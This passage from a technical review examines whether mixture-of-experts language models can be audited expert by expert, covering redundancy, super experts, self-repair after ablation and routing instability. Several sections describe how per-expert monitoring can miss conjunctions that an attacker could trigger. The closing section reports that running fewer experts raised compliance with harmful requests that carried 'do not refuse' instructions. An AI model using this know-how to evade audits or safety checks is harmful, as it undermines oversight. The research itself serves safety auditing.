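| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 | 2.633 |

At the tested layers from 0 to 9, losing seven of eight experts raised the average loss by no more than about 0.083, which corresponds to an 8% lower probability for the correct token. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed at these layers because deleting almost any choice of experts there would look harmless. At layer 15, the last layer, the loss rose by an average of 0.431, which corresponds to a 35% lower probability.

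The damage was also uneven across tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 at every layer, including the last, so most tokens barely changed and a minority accounted for most of the damage. At layer 9, one token in 20 lost at least half of the probability of its correct continuation. At layer 15, one in 20 kept at most a fourteenth of that probability. These tokens matter more than the average to a safety auditor, who is looking for rare failures.

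### Why single removals don't add up

If removing each of eight experts in turn changes nothing, this doesn't show that all eight are harmless or that none of them does anything. Suppose two experts each have a reading of +1 along some direction and a weight of ½, and a behaviour appears whenever the total weighted reading is at least 0.5. With both experts the total is 1, and removing either one leaves 0.5, so the behaviour remains. Removing both leaves 0 and the behaviour disappears, so the two experts together are its whole cause.

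The opposite happens when a behaviour requires both experts. Removing either one eliminates it, so the two effects add up to twice the real total. In the table below, 1 means an ability is intact and 0 means it is gone.

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss minus the two single losses | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
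| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

Single removals give the right total only in the middle row. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Meets Synergy*, estimate the fifth column for real experts. They write the loss as a function of which experts remain and approximate it with its first and second derivatives at the full model. For two experts, this gives

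cost of removing i and j ≈ cost of i alone + cost of j alone + Hᵢⱼ

A positive Hᵢⱼ means redundancy, as in the top row, because each expert covers for the other. A negative one means synergy, as in the bottom row. Lin and colleagues describe synergy as one expert cancelling the other's errors. Computing the exact second derivatives of a large model would be too expensive, so they use

Hᵢⱼ ≈ average over tokens of gᵢ gⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

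where aᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as expert i's weighted output grows. If two experts never run on the same token, the product is always zero. If they do, it is positive when both push the loss in the same direction and negative when they push in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues use these estimates to choose which experts to keep in a smaller model, and that model outperformed those from earlier selection methods.

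The estimates take little compute, since a layer of 128 experts has only 8,128 pairs, but they have three weaknesses as the basis for a guarantee. First, the derivatives describe small changes around the full model, but removing an expert is a large change. Second, if a pair is redundant on some tokens and synergistic on others, its measured interaction can average out to zero. Third, the method considers only pairs. If any one of three experts is enough for a behaviour, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and the behaviour disappears only when all three are removed.

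Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, account for larger groups. An expert's Shapley value is the amount it contributes when it joins, averaged over every possible order of adding the experts one at a time. These values always add up to the total effect, unlike the effects of removing single experts. In the top row of the table, whichever expert joins first contributes everything, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

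Calculating exact values requires a measurement for every subset of experts. There are 256 subsets of the eight experts active on one token, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets of the 64 experts in a layer of OLMoE. In *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the values from random samples, favouring experts that the router weights heavily. They removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen2-57B-A14B and kept more than 96% of its average accuracy on standard tests.

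But a Shapley value is an expert's share of the credit and doesn't predict what removing that expert will do. Expert A's value is ½ in every row of the table, although removing A has no effect in the first row, halves the ability in the second and eliminates it in the third. An auditor who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know which row applies. Redundancy may help explain why Monet still produced toxic text after Park and colleagues removed one-seventh of its experts.

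### Overlapping inputs, different contributions

Tian and colleagues found that different experts' inputs occupy heavily overlapping subspaces, which makes interactions more of a problem than if each expert on a token handled a separate part of the vector. For each expert, they collected vectors that the router sent to it and found the 128 dimensions that best captured them. They then compared these subspaces at three layers in each of six models. On their index, a value of 1 means that two experts' subspaces are about as far apart as one expert's overall subspace is from a local patch of its own inputs. The index ranged from 0.78 to 1.06.

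The researchers next examined whether the router chooses experts that complement each other. They ranked each token's experts by routing score and measured how much of the vector the earlier ones left unexplained. Then they compared how much of that remainder the next selected expert explained with how much the strongest unselected one would have. The selected expert explained more in all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank tested. But its lead grew in every combination when they replaced the earlier experts with other sets of the same size. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, the lead averaged 2.6 percentage points with the actual earlier experts and 8.4 with the substitutes. The smaller lead with the actual experts means that experts selected together overlap in much of what they explain.

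An auditor still needs to check the later experts, because they contribute too. Adding the next expert improved the model's prediction of the next token in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003. Replacing the seven lower-ranked experts in that layer did more damage than replacing the top one. Tian and colleagues measured overlap in what the experts receive, but two experts can do quite different things with similar inputs, so an auditor who clears one learns little about the other.

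A single subject can also be spread over many experts. Zhou and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute strongly in one domain, such as medicine or mathematics, but not in the others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 21 experts in each layer held an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons. These experts held about 83% of that domain's neurons, and the rest were scattered among the other 107 experts. Several of these experts can run on the same token, so even an accurate description of each may miss what they produce together.

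Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, make the stronger claim that most of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are near-duplicates. They described each expert with 14 numbers that show how its activity on maths problems divides among four kinds of reasoning step and ten stages of the solution. The average similarity between experts, on a scale where 1 is identical, exceeded 0.886 in every layer. They call each set of 14 numbers a co-activation profile, but it records when an expert runs, not which others run with it. Two experts that are active throughout a solution would get matching profiles even if their outputs had nothing in common, so the result shows that the experts work at similar times, not that they do the same work.

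An auditor could use statistics on which experts run together to narrow the search to common pairs. Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025), in *FLAME-MoE*, trained seven open models with 64 experts per layer and found that most pairs seldom run on the same token. Concentrating on the common pairs is a sensible way to look for problems, but rare pairs can still occur, and larger combinations are too numerous to sample. OLMoE has 4.4 billion possible sets of eight experts at each layer, and the two million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used could have shown at most 0.05% of them.

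*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an exception. In the model's first several layers, a fixed formula assigns experts to each token based on its number in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 129,280 tokens, so each of these layers can use at most 129,280 different sets of experts, and an auditor could check them all.

### How much depends on the shared expert

A shared expert belongs to every combination, so any interaction with it affects every token. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which popularised the design, tested whether routed experts could replace it. In a model with one shared expert and seven active routed ones, the researchers switched off the shared expert and activated an eighth routed expert instead. They concluded that the shared expert held essential knowledge that the routed experts lacked. But the routed experts had trained alongside a shared expert from the start, so training did not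 push them to learn what it already supplied. The test therefore shows that this model depends on its shared expert, but it doesn't establish that every mixture-of-experts model needs one.

Training matched models with and without a shared expert is a fairer test of the design. *OLMoE* (2024) compared a model that ran four of 32 routed experts with one that ran three of 31 plus a shared expert. Including the shared expert reduced the number of possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. The researchers saw this loss of flexibility as a drawback, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), a shared expert improved results on one benchmark and made little difference on two others.

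In a newer and more detailed comparison, Li and colleagues trained two models with 66 experts per layer and eight active, one with two shared experts and one with none. Zeroing a shared expert did far more damage than zeroing a routed one at every stage of training they checked. They also replaced the router with random selection, one layer at a time. This did much less harm in the early and middle layers of the model with shared experts than in the model without them, because the shared experts supplied most of the output. In further models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, the advantage of shared experts shrank or vanished as the number of active experts rose from six to ten.

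An auditor of such a model should therefore examine the shared experts first. Their dominance also makes the evidence on redundancy harder to interpret. Engmann and colleagues never removed the shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the routed experts in those models may look unimportant partly because a shared expert contributes most of the layer's output.

Li and colleagues also use the same convexity argument to prove a limit on how much the choice of routed experts can change a layer's output. For a given input vector, the auditor runs each routed expert alone with the shared experts and records the output. When the routing weights sum to one, the output for any selection is a weighted average of these recorded outputs, so it can't be further from the actual output than the furthest of them. With 64 routed experts, 64 measurements cover billions of possible selections.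 If the weights sum to less than one, as in the models that Li and colleagues trained, the auditor must also record the output of the shared experts alone. The limit holds only for the vector tested, so an auditor would have to extend it to every vector that can reach the layer.

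## How do experts affect later layers and other tokens?

An expert's output stays in the residual stream after its layer, so every later router and expert at the same position receives a state that includes it. Attention can also carry it to later positions in the text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the input to an expert in the last layer already contains 376 expert outputs from its own position, eight from each of the 47 earlier layers. In a 1,000-token prompt, about 376,000 expert outputs can influence the state at the last token. An auditor who has limited what one layer adds still has to find out how that addition affects later layers.

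### Three experts that all pass

Suppose an auditor monitors one direction in the state and requires that no expert add more than 1 along it. Expert A writes a = 1 at token 1, which names a poison. Expert B writes b = 1 at token 2, which asks for a dose. Both signals lie at right angles to the monitored direction. Attention copies a to token 2, where expert C, in a later layer, adds this amount along the monitored direction:

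4 × max(0, a + b − 1.5)

| Signals present at token 2 | a + b − 1.5 | Amount C adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 |
| Only a | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only b | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2 |

An audit that varies one expert at a time might start from a prompt with neither signal. Switching on A or B alone leaves the monitored reading at 0, and removing C changes nothing because C was adding 0. All three experts pass, yet the model breaks the limit whenever both signals are present.

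Random sampling is unlikely to reveal the problem. If each signal occurs independently in one prompt in 10,000, both occur in one prompt in 100 million, and an auditor who tested a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing them together. An attacker could write a prompt that contains both. Once the auditor has such a prompt, ablation works well, since removing any one of the three experts lowers the reading from 2 to 0.

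The auditor could also test C on every combination of a and b, and would find the output of 2. But C is only a problem if both signals can reach it. The model stays within the limit if no attention head copies a to token 2, or if A and B never respond to the same text. To clear C, the auditor therefore needs facts about A, B and attention that aren't in C's weights. This example doesn't settle whether such conjunctions rule out part-by-part verification in general.

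Real experts can easily compute conjunctions because each one applies a threshold function to one list of numbers and multiplies the result by a second list. If an entry in the first list equals signal a and the matching entry in the second equals signal b, their product is about 0.73 when both signals are 1 and exactly 0 when either is 0. The expert's third matrix can then scale the product to any size.

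### Super experts and attention sinks

Some experts in trained models matter almost entirely because of what later layers do with their output. Su and colleagues discovered them while studying massive activations, which are a few numbers in the state that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. To find the source of these activations, they recorded the largest number each expert wrote. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three highest values came from one expert each in layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0), and those experts were numbers 68, 92 and 82. These values were between 430 and 744, while the fourth-ranked expert reached 63.5 and the tenth reached 12.1.

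Su and colleagues call these super experts. An expert qualifies if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output is both in the top 0.5% and more than a tenth of the highest value. The same three experts qualified on English, Chinese, mathematical, programming, legal and medical text, and in four versions of the model from different stages of training.

The three experts build up the massive activation together. In each of them, the weight mainly responsible writes to entry 940 of the 2,048 numbers in the state. Removing the super expert in one layer eliminated that layer's contribution, and removing all three eliminated the massive activations entirely. Later attention layers depend on these activations in the following way:

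1. At the first token of the text, the routers give the super experts exceptionally high scores, so these experts run there and write very large numbers.
2. Normalisation divides the first token's state by its overall size. This shrinks every other entry, so attention can copy very little from that token.
3. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it receives most of the attention.

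Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. An attention head's weights over the tokens must sum to one, even when no token has anything useful to copy. A sink lets the head put its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing. Su and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work and illustrate the last two steps with Llama-2-7B, a dense model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that removing the three super experts cut attention to the first token by roughly 90% across layers.

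They then skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them and measured the damage to the models' abilities. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The other rows are average scores, where higher is better.

| Model and test | Intact | Super experts removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
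| Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine standard tasks | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode, five harder tasks | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1, five harder tasks | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B lost most of its abilities on the harder tasks when three of its 6,144 experts were removed. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly every answer turned into repetition that continued to the length limit. On the standard tasks, accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% for easy science questions, but from 89.6% to 42.4% for grade-school maths problems.

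DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts out of 15,677, and removing them was almost as destructive. The random control is less informative here because five of the ten are shared experts. Ten experts drawn at random would nearly all be routed experts, which run on a small fraction of tokens. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing shared experts, regardless of their role in attention.

DeepSeek-R1's collapse was also hard to detect from its perplexity, which rose from 3.33 to 5.18, an increase of 0.44 in average loss. Engmann and colleagues measured almost the same increase when they removed seven of eight active experts in the last layer of OLMoE. With this increase, DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly every ability tested. An auditor who measured only the average loss on ordinary text could badly underestimate the effect of removing experts.

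An isolated audit of expert 68 would show that the expert writes an enormous number to entry 940. If the audit used typical inputs, it would also show that this happens at the first token. But it would probably describe the expert as something like "responds to the start of a text", which sounds unimportant. Checking which tokens the expert directly promotes would help little, because its main effect comes through attention. Nothing inside the expert shows that attention heads dozens of layers later rely on entry 940.

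Super experts would also fail an audit that limited the size of each expert's output. An auditor who deleted every expert that failed would break the model. Raising the limit for all experts isn't a good solution either, because the new limit would have to be more than ten times what almost any other expert needs.

Large outputs alone don't make an expert essential, because its position in the model also matters. Su and colleagues found three experts in the last layer that also produce extreme outputs. Removing them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71 and did not make the model's answers repetitive. No later attention layer uses these experts' outputs.

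### How one layer prepares the next router's choice

An expert also influences which experts run after it, because it changes the state that later routers score. Ye and colleagues studied this by splitting the state into a part that affects the router's scores, which they call router-visible, and a router-blind remainder.

The visible part of the state is its projection onto the space spanned by the router's learned vectors, and the blind part is the rest. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 router vectors in each layer and 2,048 numbers in the state, so the visible part has at most 128 dimensions and the blind part at least 1,920. The selected experts process both parts. The next layer's router has different vectors, so it can use information that the current router can't.

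Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on six models to predict the top-scoring expert from either part of the state.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They conclude that experts transform the blind part at one layer into the signal that the next router reads. They also report that the blind part changes little from one layer to the next, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90, while the visible part changes much more.

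The sizes of the two parts could explain some of these differences. A classifier gets far more input from 1,920 dimensions than from 128. Any two 1,920-dimensional spaces inside a 2,048-dimensional one must also share at least 1,792 dimensions, so some stability in the blind part is unsurprising. The visible parts of neighbouring layers can differ simply because the two routers read different directions. The visible part's 35% accuracy is also far better than random guessing among 128 experts, which would be right less than 1% of the time, although Ye and colleagues say this part has almost no information about the next choice.

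The blind part predicts the current layer's top expert fairly well (67% in the table), even though it cannot affect that choice. Its ability to predict the next layer's choice could therefore also be partly correlation rather than cause. Changing an expert's output and recording which experts the next router selects would test for a causal effect directly.

An auditor can still check the router-visible part of an expert's output exactly. If the output lies entirely in a later router's blind part, it cannot directly change that router's scores, except through normalisation. The auditor would have to repeat the check for each later router. Even then, attention or another expert could transform the output into something the router does respond to.

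### Experts or paths as the unit of audit

If experts work in sequence, an auditor might do better to examine the sequence than individual experts. Ye and colleagues followed 500 occurrences of the colon through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-scoring expert at each layer. The colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

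They then collected paths for about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. Each path was the list of top-scoring experts in layers 8 to 16. Tokens that shared a path often had related meanings, even across languages. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name for Lenovo. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts are polysemantic but paths are monosemantic, and that the path is therefore the natural unit for interpreting these models.

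Their quantitative test is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that the visible part groups different words by their function. They sorted the tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, using either the visible part, the blind part or the whole state, and grouped tokens that stayed in matching clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. An automated judge found at least 95% of the sampled groups interpretable in all three cases. Ten examples from a group based on the visible part included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. But the test clustered states instead of using actual paths, and it didn't score single experts for comparison. Ye and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that experts are polysemantic.

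Herbst and colleagues found that a short label describes most experts fairly well. This seems to conflict with what Ye and colleagues found, partly because the two teams measured different things. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages in which an expert made its largest contributions. Ye and colleagues counted a token whenever an expert had the top score, even if the expert added little to the state. Both findings would be correct if an expert did one thing strongly and many others weakly.

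A path will also look more specific than an expert. Tokens that share nine top experts are a subset of the tokens that share any one of them, and a smaller set is usually easier to describe. Clear descriptions of paths therefore don't show that the path produces the behaviour. These paths also leave out most of the computation, because they include only the top expert in each layer, while gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight.

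A better test of a pathway is whether it works alone. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) calls a pathway self-sufficient if removing the experts outside it barely affects performance. The models in that study learned repeatable routing patterns but still relied on all their experts, so the patterns failed the test. The researchers then trained models while randomly switching off experts that contributed less than 10% of a layer's output. This made the pathways much more robust and had little effect on performance. A designer may be able to train a model whose pathways are suitable for auditing, but an auditor can't assume an existing model has them.

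Zhou and colleagues offer a third candidate, a set of neurons spread across many experts and layers. They ranked neurons by importance for each domain and zeroed the top 10%. With the programming set removed, six models solved at most 0.4% of the problems in two programming benchmarks. With either of two mathematics sets removed, they solved at most 1.1% of grade-school problems and 7.6% of harder ones. When the researchers used their pruning method to remove the same number of neurons, scores stayed within five points of the original.

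These sets clearly contain neurons that the tasks need, but they include neurons that other domains also use. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the results don't show whether its other abilities survived. Some sets also mattered less. Three models still scored 46% to 77% on the matching tasks after the set for generating Chinese text was removed.

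| Unit | Main evidence | Number an auditor would face |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Labels predict where the expert contributes most | 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Path of top-scoring experts | Tokens on the same path have related meanings | About 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers of gpt-oss-20b |
| Set of neurons for a domain | Removing the set eliminates the ability in some domains | One for each domain the auditor defines |

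The ten million tokens that Ye and colleagues used could have followed at most ten million of the 35 trillion possible paths. Many of the rest may never occur, but an auditor who wants a guarantee would have to prove that. Experts are the only ones of these units that an auditor can list completely without first deciding which behaviours to look for, which makes them convenient to audit even if they don't best explain what the model does.

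### When later layers compensate for an ablation

An expert may matter even if an auditor sees no change after removing it, because later components can behave differently once it is gone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that removing one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate, even in models whose training never involved switching components off. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in several models and found such self-repair in many later layers. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied between heads.

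*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of attention heads compensating for removed ones in GPT-2 small, an early dense model. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing that name. With all heads intact, "Mary" scores 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing the three heads lowers the lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

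Two experts in one layer can be redundant in the same way, but here the redundancy can extend across layers. Gong and colleagues prove that it can defeat any audit that only removes single components from the intact model. They construct a backup component and an irrelevant one with identical activations, derivatives and ablation effects. No score based on those measurements can distinguish the two before the main component is removed, after which only the backup matters.

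They measure each candidate's effect with and without the main components, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows when those components are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The auditor has to choose the main components first. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, searching for backups to one suspect expert would take about 12,000 evaluations, two for each of the other experts. If the auditor started from pairs of suspects instead, there would be nearly 19 million pairs to consider.

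Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair comes from later components reducing their opposition to a weakened signal, rather than from a backup switching on. They asked four dense models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Many later components opposed those neurons while the model was intact. When the researchers weakened the main signal, the opposition weakened in proportion, so the later components appeared to be compensating.

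Suppose that a main neuron adds 4 points to the correct answer and a later one, which Ahmad and colleagues would call a counterweight, subtracts 1 in response. The correct answer leads by 3. Without the main neuron, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and subtracts 0, so the lead is 0. The ablation has lowered the lead by 3, although the main neuron was contributing 4. Ahmad and colleagues write a later component's contribution as

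E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal, equal to 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it matches the opposite answer. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. In the example, own is 0 and γ is −1. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between.

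Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence as Gong and colleagues. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The backups in Gong and colleagues' example were already contributing 0.57 in the intact model, so they weren't fully dormant either. This is encouraging for auditors, because they don't have to remove anything to find a component that already responds to the main signal. But the evidence on the four larger models comes from a single task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

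The formula also shows a problem with setting components to zero. If a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, the neutral value is 2. Setting the activation to 0 on a true statement pushes the signal past the value for a false statement, to λ = −2, instead of removing it. Zeroing an expert can cause the same problem if its usual output isn't centred on zero.

### Compensation in mixture-of-experts models

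The self-repair experiments above removed attention heads, attention layers or neurons, and the evidence on experts is less direct. Mixtures can also compensate within the layer, because the router can select a substitute. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) write in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that when a designer deletes an expert the router would have chosen, the expert with the next-highest score takes its place and the layer recalculates the weights.

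Suppose three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0.9, and the layer runs the top two. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an auditor zeroes the first expert's output, the second still has a weight of 0.27 and the third doesn't run. If the auditor deletes the first expert from the router's list, the second and third run with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. Both procedures remove the same expert, but the next layer receives quite different vectors. An audit report should state which procedure the auditor used.

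Tseng and colleagues developed a pruning method that accounts for which experts run together and how much each contributes. When they removed 40% to 50% of the experts, it did better in most comparisons with methods that score experts separately. The main method treats each layer independently, though, and they offer only preliminary results for interactions between layers.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports similar redundancy in a mixture-of-experts model that solved about 65% of the grade-school maths problems it was tested on. Removing one high-contributing expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-contributing ones. The researchers suggest that the low-contributing experts are redundant or that the router redistributes their work. The removals alone can't distinguish these explanations, and self-repair in later layers could also explain the result.

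Blocking a single expert can still be informative. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), researchers blocked single experts that they had linked to particular kinds of words. The probability they tracked fell by 33.7% for words about time and 23.2% for words about places, while blocking a random expert had no effect. For time, also blocking up to 99 neighbouring experts made no further difference. For two other categories, blocking the linked expert changed almost nothing because the router seldom selected it on the test prompts.

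An ablation with no visible effect can therefore mean that the expert wasn't running, that it was adding very little, or that something compensated for its loss. The auditor can rule out the first explanation by recording the routes, and check the second by measuring how far the ablation moves the state. Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert from OLMoE moved the state 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first, so the small effects they saw in early layers could occur without any compensation.

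The auditor can test for compensation in later layers by removing the expert and holding later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the lead for the correct name fell by a further 0.57. In a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor would also have to hold the later routes fixed, because removing the expert could otherwise change which experts run.

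## Does an audit stay valid when the routing changes?

An audit normally tests an expert on the inputs the router sent it during the audit. New kinds of text, an edit elsewhere in the model, compression or even a rounding error can change which inputs the expert receives. The expert may then do things nobody has checked, even if its weights stay the same. A proof that covers every vector the expert could receive remains true when the routing changes, but a label or a sample test covers only the inputs it was based on.

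The simplest way to change the routing is to give the model new text. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that when DeepSeek-V2-Lite processes text on a narrow topic, about six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer handle most of the tokens. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared text about hazardous biology and cybersecurity with Wikipedia articles. Experts that the hazardous text used heavily often received few tokens from Wikipedia. An auditor who tested those experts on Wikipedia would therefore have few tokens to judge them by, and those tokens would come from the wrong subjects.

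### How a tiny change can swap two experts

Top-k routing has a sharp cutoff. Suppose that expert i has the eighth-highest score at some input x, expert j has the ninth-highest, and the two scores are equal. A tiny change to x in one direction makes the layer run i, and a tiny change in the other direction makes it run j. The softmax gives equal scores equal weights, so j takes over i's weight g and the other seven weights stay the same. The layer's output therefore moves by

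g × ‖Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eight weights sum to one and the expert at the cutoff has the smallest, so g is at most 0.125. If g is 0.125 and the two experts' outputs differ by a vector of length 8, the output jumps by 1.

Many proofs about neural networks rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ. Here, two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the cutoff give outputs about 1 apart, so L would have to be about 1,000, and for inputs a millionth apart, about a million. No finite L works for the whole layer unless experts with tied routing scores always produce the same output.

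An auditor can still use such arguments at a safe distance from a tie. Each score is the dot product of x with an expert's router vector w, so moving x by δ changes the gap between two scores by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ × δ. The route stays the same as long as

δ < (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

for every selected expert i and every unselected expert j, where s is an expert's score. If the gap is 0.02 and the two router vectors differ by a length of 2, no change shorter than 0.01 can swap that pair. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 960 such pairs per token in each layer, which a computer can check easily. (Only the router-visible part of a change affects the scores, so the true margin is often wider.) The difficulty is that the margin has to hold at all 48 layers, and a swap in one layer can cause a much larger change in the input to the next.

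Limits that still hold after averaging, such as a cap on every expert's reading along one direction, also hold when the router selects different experts. A claim that depends on which experts were selected may no longer be true after the routing changes.

### The same model in different software

Rounding errors are enough to cause these swaps in practice. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In the 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Two programs that run the same model may add in different orders.

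Researchers have measured the consequences because reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's responses and another to update its weights. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with one program and processed the same text again with the other. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) made a similar comparison at 6,000 positions in another model's responses. In each study, the two programs used the same weights.

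| | Ma and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat |
| Programs compared | SGLang and Megatron | vLLM and Transformers |
| Routing decisions that differed | about 10% | about 15% |
| Tokens with the same experts in every layer | 6% | 8% |

More than 90% of tokens therefore went through a different set of experts somewhere in the model. If an auditor records routes using research software and the operator serves the model with different software, the audited routes will rarely match the deployed ones exactly.

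The effect on the output was usually small but sometimes large. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to the likeliest next tokens. In 9.9% of cases, one probability was more than 1.65 times the other, compared with 0.003% in a dense model. The share rose from 4.5% at positions where all the routes agreed to 18.5% where they differed in at least seven of the 24 layers. The pattern was just as clear when swaps between nearly tied experts were ignored. They warn that this is only a correlation. Even where all the routes at a position agreed, the mixture's probabilities differed more between programs than the dense model's did, perhaps because of swaps at earlier tokens.

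Ma and colleagues tested whether different routes caused the disagreement by recording which experts ran in the first program and forcing the second to use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The dense model Qwen3-8B had a divergence of 0.00064, so different routes accounted for most of the mixture's extra disagreement. *Relax* (2026) reports a separate test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which the same technique reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%.

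If the operator logs which experts ran, an auditor could also use this technique to replay those routes and examine much more closely the computation that produced a particular answer. Replaying routes helps in investigating an incident, but it doesn't show which routes the next prompt will take.

### When other users' prompts affect the route

Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the rest of the batch can affect a token's route in two ways. The first is accidental. Ma and colleagues explain that requests join and leave a batch continually, and that the software may choose a different calculation routine for each batch size. The routines are mathematically equivalent but round differently, which can change the token's route when experts' scores are nearly tied.

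Loading an expert's weights from memory takes time, so some serving methods deliberately move tokens to experts that other requests in the batch already need. Suppose a token's two highest-scoring experts are A and B, and the rest of the batch is using A and C. The method may run A and C on the token to avoid loading B. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) points out that under such methods a token's computation depends on the other requests in its batch. A whole-model guarantee would then have to cover every prompt in every possible batch.

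Potraghloo and colleagues also measured how much results vary when nothing about the model changes. They gave 472 harmful requests to each of seven models, then reran the test four times with the requests in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of requests that a model answered shifted by up to 2.75 percentage points, or about 13 requests. They attribute the variation to batched calculations that aren't exactly reproducible. So if a safety score moved by two points after an update, an auditor would need to rerun the test on the old model to know whether the update had any effect.

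### Running fewer experts than the auditor tested

An operator can speed up a model by running fewer experts per token, which in common serving software takes a one-line change. Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effect on refusals in nine models, keeping about two-thirds of the experts that the router would normally select. They used harmful requests with added instructions not to refuse. The share that the model answered rose significantly in three of the nine models:

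- Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0% of the requests, up from 46.6%. Human annotators put the rise at 13.6 points instead of 18.4.
- OLMoE answered 9.5 points more.
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 6.6 points more.

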